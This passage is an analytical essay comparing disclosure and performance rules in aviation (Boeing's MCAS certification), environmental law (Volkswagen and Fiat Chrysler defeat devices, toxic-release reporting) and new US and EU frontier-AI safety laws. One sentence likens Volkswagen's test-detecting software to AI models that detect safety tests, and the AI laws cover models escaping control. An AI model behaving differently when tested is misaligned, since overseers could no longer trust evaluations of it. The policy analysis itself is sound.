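The rule on system failures illustrates how much the text changed. An older version in the Code of Federal Regulations already set a goal for catastrophic failures, but it also did not allow a single failure to cause one, and it required the company to find and correct the root cause of any failure during certification flights. The current version, in CustomsMobile's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, requires a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity, but omits the requirements on single failures and root causes. A company may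 still have to meet them under whichever standard it uses, but readers can no longer tell from the regulation.

The effect on accidents is hard to measure because small aircraft stay in service for decades and most of the fleet predates 2017. Any change in the accident rate will appear slowly and be difficult to separate from the effects of other changes. The rewrite is good evidence that a regulator can move technical detail into standards, but not yet that doing so makes flying safer.

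### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a faulty sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

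MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as the rules required in certain high-speed turns. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS acted when that angle became too large. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

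Boeing mentioned the MCAS software to FAA officials in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In June 2013, Boeing staff warned that calling MCAS a new function might mean a "greater certification and training impact", according to minutes quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority published in September 2020. The staff decided to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The plan seems to have worked. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA. Boeing also indicated that MCAS would seldom activate, and the FAA did not review it in detail.

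Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled badly as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to those conditions and increased the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Briefings mentioned the change but played it down, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

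Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing produced a great deal of paperwork. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, spent two weeks reading it. Many documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speeds. It based its final safety assessment on revision C of the software requirements, but the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

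Boeing submitted its hazard analysis too late for the FAA to influence the design, and sent only a summary. The assumptions behind the analysis stayed in internal Boeing documents. The reviewers also found that Boeing had used parts of several FAA guidance documents without following any in full, and they saw no formal record of which parts it had used. If a manufacturer may choose its own method, it has to tell the regulator which one it chose so that the regulator can judge whether the choice was sound.

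Some people inside Boeing also lacked an accurate description of MCAS. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the House committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### How Boeing classed the hazard

The severity class determined how much protection MCAS needed. Boeing classed a false activation as no worse than "hazardous", so the limit was one in 10 million per flight hour and the principle against single failures did not apply. Boeing then factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the equipment had to meet a limit of only about 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard use of a figure meant for choosing flight tests.

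The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would recognise the problem within one second and respond within three more. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. Boeing also assumed that the pilot would fully correct each activation, so it concluded that several activations were no more dangerous than one.

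Boeing had evidence against the first assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". In ten seconds, the redesigned MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing was not required to give the FAA this result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that the FAA received it. The committee thought the episode "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement".

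But the four-second assumption came from the FAA's guidance for test pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second part back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no study to support it. NASA research with working airline pilots had recorded much longer times. A fuller description from Boeing would have included this assumption, but an FAA engineer might have accepted it because it matched the agency's guidance.

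None of the standard calculations would have revealed the mistake, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to pilot error. DO-178C would not have helped much either, because it is used to check that a program meets its requirements, and here the requirements were unsafe.

### Would a better description have helped?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The reviewers wrote that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser if they had fully understood MCAS. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. The reviewers also recommended that the FAA refuse any function description split among several documents.

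This is an expert judgement made with hindsight, and events after the first crash suggest that information alone might not have been enough. The FAA's engineers studied MCAS in detail after that crash. American Machinist reports that in December 2018 the agency estimated the fleet would have about 15 accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later, when the FAA had the information but had misjudged how urgent the danger was.

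Republicans on the House committee called the majority's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason for caution about the report's claims of deliberate concealment. Its account of what the FAA did not know is better supported, because other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification, which was the basis for the news reports about the missing documents. In February 2021 the office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

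### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people in the companies it regulates. Most aviation authorities do this, because manufacturers employ far more specialists than any government can. At the time of the review, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, some of whom had little experience.

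The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself. It also found that internal procedures discouraged Boeing's delegated engineers from talking to their FAA counterparts.

Those engineers worked for Boeing while representing the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of the engineers had agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. In 2016 another raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the combination that later caused both crashes, but did not tell the FAA. The committee noted that not every such omission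 broke FAA rules.

### The 2020 Act and what followed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, even where the FAA has delegated the approval. This includes the workings and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. Manufacturers must also submit the safety assessments for such systems.

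Under this duty to describe its methods, Boeing could still build a system like MCAS but would have to explain it to the FAA. As with offshore safety cases, the description goes to the regulator, not the public.

Section 115 of the Act also required the FAA to revise its guidance so that manufacturers clearly document technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. The FAA did this in the 2024 edition. Under the new guidance, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can act on it in time, and change the system or the task if not. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need to confirm their findings in a simulator or in flight. They must also identify and justify the assumptions and data behind their analysis.

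The FAA has since added a management-based rule, which took effect in May 2024 and requires aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems. Safety+Health's *FAA rule means more aviation entities required to have a safety management* describes these systems as an organisation-wide approach to controlling risk. The 2019 reviewers had suggested such a system as one way to give safety staff independence from the designers whose work they assess.

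The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers, but with tighter limits. Except in routine matters, the 2020 Act bars the FAA from delegating approval of design features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three years, starting in June. That September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, which clear individual finished aircraft to fly, for some 737 MAX and 787 jets. The FAA had taken over that work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Under the new arrangement, Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare its own inspections with Boeing's.

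## Environmental rules: required technology, measured limits and reported plans

Limits on measured pollution have worked less well than one might expect, mainly because firms learned what the regulator measured and when. Pollution should suit rules that set a result and leave the method to the firm, because a regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney or an exhaust pipe. In aviation, by contrast, nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to observe a failure rate of one in a billion. American environmental law contains many rules that set a result, as well as rules based on particular technologies and rules that make firms report and plan, so researchers can compare all three.

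### Choosing the "best available" technology

A technology-based standard requires a firm to control its pollution as well as a known technology can. In the strictest version, the rule names the device. More often, the regulator picks a device and sets the limit at the emissions it achieves. A firm may then use anything that performs as well, though buying the device the regulator picked is the safest way to comply. At a workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarised, one participant distinguished these limits from limits based on acceptable risk.

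The Clean Air Act requires large new plants in areas with acceptable air to use the "best available control technology". Since the late 1980s the EPA has recommended five steps for choosing it:

1. List every technology that could control the pollutant.
2. Remove those that would not work at this plant.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they prevent.
4. Start with the most effective, and reject it only if its cost, energy use or side effects are too great.
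5. Take the best one left and write a limit based on it into the plant's permit.

The fourth step needs the most judgement. Suppose a boiler emits 100 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. A catalyst would remove 90 tonnes for $900,000 a year, or $10,000 a tonne. A better burner would remove 50 tonnes for $100,000 a year, or $2,000 a tonne. The catalyst would remove 40 more tonnes than the burner for another $800,000, or $20,000 for each extra tonne. An official who accepts costs up to $12,000 a tonne could defend choosing the catalyst based on its average cost, or the burner based on the cost of the extra tonnes.

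The EPA sets water pollution limits for whole industries. It divides an industry into categories, sends the plants detailed questionnaires about their equipment and discharges, takes samples at some of them, and bases the strictest limits on the best performers. The EPA therefore needs descriptions of plants' methods before it can write the standard. This gives firms a reason to be wary of describing an unusually good method, because the EPA may later expect it of everyone.

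Technology-based standards are popular with regulators because they are easy to enforce. Before 1972, American water law relied mainly on the condition of the river, so an official had to work out which of several factories had polluted it. Under a technology-based standard, the official checks each factory against its own permit to see whether the equipment is installed and running and the discharges are within the limit, without first estimating the harm to fish or people. The drawback is that a factory on a large, fast river may have to spend as much on treatment as one on a small stream.

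### What required technology does to innovation

Economists have long objected that requiring a particular technology discourages invention. Once a firm has installed the approved equipment, it gains nothing by polluting less, and if it finds a better method, the regulator may make that the new minimum. Coglianese and Nash report the general view that performance standards can accommodate new technology in ways that prescriptive standards usually cannot, but the evidence is more mixed.

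In 1995 the economists Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins compared the insulation of new homes across American states from 1979 to 1988. Builders used more insulation where energy cost more or insulation cost less. Building codes that required insulation had no measurable effect, perhaps because many builders already met them. That finding counts against prescriptive rules, but it concerns the spread of existing technology and provides little evidence about invention.

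Power plants provide a closer test. From the late 1970s, federal rules effectively required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. In 1990 Congress created a market in emission allowances, so a plant that removed more sulphur could sell the allowances it did not need. In a 2003 paper, David Popp, another economist, examined scrubber patents and plant records from both periods. Inventors had patented more under the old rules, but their inventions mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run. Under the new system, inventions also made scrubbers remove more sulphur.

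Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell studied the same technology over a longer period. They found that patenting rose sharply only when the federal government began to regulate sulphur dioxide around 1970, and that the 1990 market did not produce another surge. Patents are a rough measure, since many inventions never reach a plant. Still, the two studies are consistent. Requiring a technology creates a market for inventors, who have good reason to make the approved device cheaper but little reason to make it cleaner than the rule requires.

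### How Volkswagen passed the test

The EPA limited nitrogen oxides from diesel cars but let manufacturers choose their engines and emission controls. The limit for the Volkswagen models in the emissions scandal was 0.07 grams per mile. To certify a model, the manufacturer ran a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds, while instruments analysed the exhaust.

Diesel engineers have a reason to use emission controls sparingly. One common control reduces nitrogen oxide by sending some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the oxygen level and temperature of combustion. According to the English judgment *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Cockerill, 2026), this also generally makes the engine less efficient and increases soot. A car that used this control only during testing would pass the test and use less fuel on the road.

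The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test how diesel cars performed in ordinary driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the emissions they measured on the road with portable instruments. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

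| | Multiple of the limit | Grams per mile | Kilograms over 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car exactly at the limit | 1 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 | 1.05 to 2.45 | 10.5 to 24.5 |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 | 0.35 to 1.4 | 3.5 to 14 |

The highest figure in the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* is 40 times the standard, or 2.8 grams per mile.

Volkswagen had written software that detected emissions tests, as some AI models now detect safety tests. The EPA's notice of violation listed the inputs the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. In the test, a car on rollers follows a known pattern of speeds with its steering wheel almost still, which hardly ever happens on a road. The software ran the emission controls in full when the readings matched the test and reduced them the rest of the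 time.

Volkswagen first blamed the road measurements on technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014, but the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, tested them again and still found too much pollution. CARB and the EPA then refused to certify the 2016 models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The measurements showed that the cars polluted too much, but the regulators needed Volkswagen's account of the software to learn why.

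A rule requiring particular equipment would not have prevented this, because the cars already had the hardware to control nitrogen oxides. An inspector would have found that hardware, but the software did not always use it when it should have.

### Do performance standards invite cheating?

Seventeen days after the EPA issued its notice on 18 September 2015, Cary Coglianese published an essay, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). He developed the argument in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017). He objects that people praise performance standards on the strength of theory, with very little research on how they work in practice, though he does not oppose such standards in general.

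His summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, points out that a firm free to choose its method can look for a cheaper way to comply, but also for a way to get around the measurement. Volkswagen got around emissions tests for seven years.

Coglianese distinguishes this from "teaching to the test", in which a firm honestly meets the standard in whatever way suits it best, even if the public gets less than the rule was meant to provide. He also describes "tunnel vision", in which the regulator measures one goal and firms sacrifice another. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults couldn't open the bottles either, so they left the caps off and put children at greater risk. The first standard for car air bags used a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that passed turned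 out to endanger children and smaller adults.

He accepts that firms can commit fraud or game the rules under any kind of regulation, but thinks performance standards may make this more likely because they focus attention narrowly on a specified goal. This is plausible, though a handful of examples isn't enough to establish how often it happens. A fair comparison would also need to count firms that install required equipment and then neglect it.

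The EPA responded to the Volkswagen case by improving its tests. A week after the notice, it told manufacturers that it would also test cars in driving patterns and conditions outside the standard procedure. It soon found illegal software in Volkswagen's larger diesel engines and in vehicles made by Fiat Chrysler. The EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations* says that the agency must keep changing its procedures "in ways that manufacturers can't anticipate", and that the vast majority of manufacturers passed.

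That is good evidence that unpredictable testing catches cheats. It is consistent with Coglianese, who also recommends closer monitoring. But unpredictable testing cannot cure tunnel vision, because a test can be accurate and still measure the wrong goal. It is also hard to tell from a test result why a car's emissions are high. A car may emit more on a cold morning because its software is protecting the engine, which the law sometimes allows, or because its maker wanted to save fuel, and the exhaust looks much the same in either case.

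### The duty to describe the software

American law did not rely on tests alone. For decades manufacturers have had to tell the EPA about every "auxiliary emission control device" in a vehicle. The term covers any element of design, including software, that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and changes how the emission controls work. Défense Terre's *Strengthening the Regulation of Defeat Devices in the European Union* (2016), a legal note by an environmental law group, sets out what a manufacturer must submit:

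- a list of all such devices in the vehicle
- what each one senses and controls
- a justification for each, in detail if it makes the emission controls less effective
- the reasons why it is not a "defeat device", the legal name for one that unlawfully weakens the controls in normal driving

Many of these devices are lawful. The EPA may allow a device that reduces emission controls if the official test substantially covers the conditions in which it operates, if the vehicle needs it to prevent damage or an accident, if it works only while the engine starts, or if an emergency vehicle needs it. The manufacturer has to say which exception applies. If the EPA thinks a device may be unlawful, it withholds the certificate until the manufacturer resolves the matter.

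The EPA also tells manufacturers how much detail it wants. It has published sample reports, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011) lets it demand records beyond those on the standard list. A similar rule in the same code, for small engines such as those in lawnmowers, asks for enough detail for the agency to judge whether a device breaks the ban. This is a useful way to draft a disclosure duty because it ties the amount of detail to a question the reader has to answer, so a firm cannot comply by submitting many pages that leave the question open.

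The duty to disclose gave the EPA grounds to accuse Fiat Chrysler on 12 January 2017 of hiding software in about 104,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram pickups, according to PBS's *EPA says Fiat Chrysler didn't disclose emissions software* (2017). The agency had found at least eight devices missing from the company's applications. DieselNet's *US EPA, California ARB notify Fiat Chrysler of Clean Air Act violations* (2017) lists them, including one that shut off exhaust recirculation at highway speed.

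Fiat Chrysler was already in breach for not disclosing the eight devices, although no regulator had yet determined that any of them was a defeat device. CARB's *Fiat-Chrysler notified of violations of federal and California air quality regulations* explains that devices like these may be lawful, but that a manufacturer breaks the law by including one without telling the regulators. The next step was for Fiat Chrysler to justify the devices.

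In its complaint of May 2017, the federal government made the two charges separately. An EPA certificate covers only vehicles that match the description in the application. The government argued that these vehicles did not match, so they had no valid certificate and the company could not lawfully sell them. It also alleged that at least one of the eight devices was a defeat device. The company settled in January 2019 and agreed to repair the vehicles and pay a civil penalty of $305 million, according to the EPA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Clean Air Act Civil Settlement Information Sheet* (2019). It also had to disclose every emission-related feature in the repaired software and keep its emissions testers organisationally separate from its vehicle designers. In 2022 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a related criminal conspiracy charge.

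Volkswagen was also subject to the duty but hid its software, and neither company was honest in its disclosures. Regulators learned of both companies' omissions from measurements of real vehicles. The duty gave those measurements legal force, because an unexplained result led to a search of the software, and failing to have described anything found there was an offence in itself.

### The English diesel cases

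Without such a duty, European regulators frequently failed to detect defeat devices from the information they received. European law banned these devices from 2007 but did not explicitly require manufacturers to list and describe this kind of software until 2016. Défense Terre notes that an older form, which asked about "measures taken against air pollution", could be read as covering some of it. But the form did not make clear whether it covered software.

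In England about 1.6 million people have sued manufacturers over diesel cars sold between roughly 2012 and 2018, many of which were approved before the 2016 change. The claimants complained of about 40 devices but did not allege that any was the same as Volkswagen's. The devices included "thermal windows", which the claimants said made the emissions controls work best at the temperatures used in the test.

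The manufacturers regarded their software settings as confidential. In 2025 Mr Justice Constable found "no proper justification" for redacting them from the court papers, according to Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings*. Mercedes had already lost almost all of its confidentiality claims over another set of documents, as the High Court's *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG & Ors* (2025) records.

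Lady Justice Cockerill ruled on the main legal questions in July 2026. She held that a device is a defeat device only if it senses the test, or the limits of the test conditions, and is meant to make the controls work better there than on the road. Showing that the controls worked less well outside the test was not enough. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), both sides agreed that these cars had to meet the emission limits only in the test. A manufacturer could therefore tune a car to do well in the test and, within broad bounds, let it pollute more on the road, which is close to what Coglianese means by teaching to the test.

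The case was decided on 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers, and most of the claims failed. Cockerill found two unlawful devices, which Constable (2026) describes in a later ruling, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*. In a Mercedes, software altered the engine's cooling under the temperatures and air pressures of the official test. The software ran on a timer that lasted slightly longer than the test. In some Peugeots and Citroëns, the software split each injection of fuel in two under conditions that matched the fastest part of the test, but this mode operated for one second on a real road.

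The judge had to infer the purpose of each device years later. In the Mercedes case, she relied partly on the timer and the German regulator's findings, and partly on the shortage of documents and the lack of a credible explanation from the company's expert. The experts' reports for the whole trial ran to more than 10,000 pages. She found the road and laboratory data hard to interpret, and none of the methods for isolating the effect of one setting was entirely satisfactory. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that, in her view, the Mercedes device did not make the emission controls less effective.

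These are private claims for damages, so they are not exactly comparable to an American regulator's action. But much of the evidence concerned what the device does and why the manufacturer thinks it lawful, which the American form requires manufacturers to state at the start. If the manufacturer had written this down before the car went on sale, the court could have checked the engineers' later explanations against it.

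The outcome may change, because the claimants intend to seek permission to appeal, according to *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) by Leigh Day, one of the firms that represent them. In another statement, Leigh Day (2026) objected that the judge had declined to follow several decisions of the European Union's highest court. Cockerill also recorded what she would have found under a broader definition, and the claimants say that, on those findings, 12 of the 20 sample vehicles would have unlawful devices. In August Constable postponed the trial on damages for every lead manufacturer except Mercedes. Mercedes has since argued that its customers suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

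### Reporting the number and leaving out the method

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American industrial plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. The EPA publishes the figures. The law that created the inventory does not limit releases or require plants to plan reductions. Its supporters hoped publicity would embarrass the worst polluters into cutting back.

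Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half in just over a decade. Some of the reductions were real, but others appeared only in the reports.

One reason reported releases can fall faster than actual releases is the reporting threshold. A plant that uses a listed chemical, for example as a cleaning solvent, generally has to report it only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds in the year. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds one year and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,900. Its actual releases have fallen by 100 pounds, but its reported releases have fallen by 4,000 because it no longer has to report. In 2008 Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline reported in Massachusetts.

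Plants can also report lower releases without emitting less by changing the formula they use, because the law lets them estimate releases and does not require them to install monitors. Some plants reclassified recycling as part of the production process, which removed the recycled material from their waste totals.

In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared plants' reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own monitors. Plants had reported large cuts in lead and nitric acid, but the monitors did not show matching falls. The digits in the reported figures for those two chemicals also departed from the pattern expected in genuine measurements. Monitors pick up pollution from many sources, so this does not prove that any particular plant misreported, but it is a serious reason to be wary of figures that nobody checks.

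*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an economics working paper from Brandeis University, points out that when regulators monitor more closely, reported releases may rise or fall, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects a check may cut its pollution, which lowers the reported figure, or it may start to report honestly what it was already releasing, which raises the figure.

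The inventory requires the plant to enter a code beside each estimate, showing whether the figure came from monitoring, a calculation of materials in and out, a standard emission factor or some other approach. Readers can use the code to judge how far to trust the number, but not to learn why it changed. A sentence saying that the plant had replaced its formula, or had fallen below the threshold for a chemical, would have exposed many of the paper reductions and taken almost no effort to write.

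### State laws that require a plan

Several states went further and required plants to write pollution-prevention plans. Massachusetts and Oregon passed the first of these laws in 1989. A typical law, like the Massachusetts one described earlier, requires a plant to plan how to cut its use of toxic chemicals and to set its own goals, but may not require it to carry out the plan. Any reduction in pollution must come largely from managers discovering savings or feeling embarrassed by what they find.

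Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this with records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws, so she could compare changes at plants subject to them with changes at other plants. She looked at the quantity of toxic chemicals each plant released, how many chemicals it reported, and whether it had taken steps to prevent pollution at the source, such as replacing a solvent. Plants under the planning laws cut their releases more and were more likely to take such steps.

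This evidence is stronger than any available for offshore safety cases because it covers many plants and has a comparison group. Following the same plants over time also accounts for permanent differences between them. It cannot rule out that states passed planning laws when their industries were already becoming cleaner. The release data also have the faults of the Toxics Release Inventory, which they come from. Planning laws encourage plants to use less of a chemical, which can take them below the reporting threshold, so part of the measured benefit could again be releases that plants no longer have to report. The finding about prevention steps eases this concern, since replacing a solvent is a real change, although the plants reported those steps themselves.

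Each new plan may also achieve less than the last. The first study of a factory finds problems such as a leaking valve or a wasteful cleaning process, which leaves fewer for the next study to find. HSE saw the same pattern when British operators resubmitted their safety cases every three years.

Planning without outside enforcement has a poorer record. After Bhopal, the American chemical industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) explains that the programme requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the neighbours about the risks and plans, but does not require any particular technology or level of safety. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox, also using the inventory, compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members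 had improved more slowly. They blamed the lack of explicit penalties for members who ignored their commitments. Massachusetts, by contrast, requires a state-certified planner to approve each plan.

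## What AI rules require developers to say about mitigations

California, New York and Illinois have adopted planning laws for AI that resemble the state laws on toxic chemicals, except that developers must carry out their plans as well as write them. Each state requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, but does not specify which mitigations to use or require a full account of those they have used. The European Union's code calls for such an account, but developers give it to a regulator and may publish much less.

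### Four texts compared

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

New York's governor signed a different bill in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the bill's whole text with one close to California's, and that text is now the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

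All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The numerical thresholds determine only which risks a developer has to write about, so they are not a performance standard.

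In Europe the binding law is the AI Act, and the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to comply with it. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the model-testing organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and notes that Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, and can expect more requests for information.

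The Code is therefore an accepted means of compliance, like the FAA's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has obeyed the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must say about mitigations | How it "approaches" applying them, plus summaries of risk assessments at release | "In detail" how it "handles" applying them, plus the same summaries | As in California, with the summaries in machine-readable form | All safety mitigations used, how they meet the Code's standard, and their limitations |
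| Who reads it | The public | The public, and a state office if it asks for copies | The public and an independent auditor | The EU AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| What the developer may withhold | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | As in California | As in California, except from the auditor | From the AI Office, only what national security law protects; from the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken a mitigation |
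| What binds the developer | Its own framework, and a ban on misleading statements | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | The AI Act, with the Code as a way to show compliance |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When it applies | Already in force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
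| Type of rule | Management-based | Management-based | Management-based, with an audit | Management-based, close to a safety case |

### California: the developer writes the rule it must obey

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics. Three of the topics concern mitigations. The developer must describe how it applies mitigations in light of its risk assessments, how it reviews whether they are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess whether the mitigations work.

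The developer chooses the thresholds that trigger a mitigation, the mitigation itself and the level of protection it is meant to provide. No clause requires filtered training data, refusal training or a classifier, or sets a minimum level of protection that these must provide.

The state can, however, enforce whatever the developer promises. Suppose a framework commits the company to removing exploit-writing material from the training data of any downloadable model that solves more than half the tasks on a named hacking test. If the company releases such a model without removing that material, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million without showing that anyone was harmed. If the framework instead promises only "mitigations proportionate to the risk", the Attorney General would have to prove that the company's measures were disproportionate, by a standard the company never stated.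 The vaguer promise is safer for the company, so it has an incentive to be vague. The National Academies warned that regulators create this incentive when they punish firms for departing from their own plans.

A developer can also change the commitments in its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The text does not require it to publish the change before acting on it.

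The second document is a transparency report, which the developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework". Mitigations come under that last item. The developer therefore has to mention a filter only if its framework called for one, whereas it must always list the languages the model supports.

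A developer must not publish materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban makes outcome statements somewhat enforceable, since a company that calls a risk "addressed" when its own tests suggest otherwise could face a penalty. Enforcement would require knowing about those tests, though, and no agency has to review the framework or the report. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services only reports of critical incidents and regular summaries of the risk from their internal use of models. Information about the tests would most likely come from an employee, and the law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

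### New York: more detail about the procedure

New York keeps the ten topics but requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. Kodama and Chen take this to mean that New York frameworks must be more detailed than California's, which is the natural reading. A developer that describes in detail how it handles mitigations should at least say which test results lead to which measures, who decides, and how the company checks that a measure worked. But the Act does not define "in detail", and no court can have interpreted the phrase because the Act does not take effect until January 2027.

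The phrase also applies only to the framework, which covers all of a developer's frontier models. New York's law requires the same four summaries as California's in the report on a particular model. A developer could therefore explain its general procedure at length but say little about what it did to the model it is releasing.

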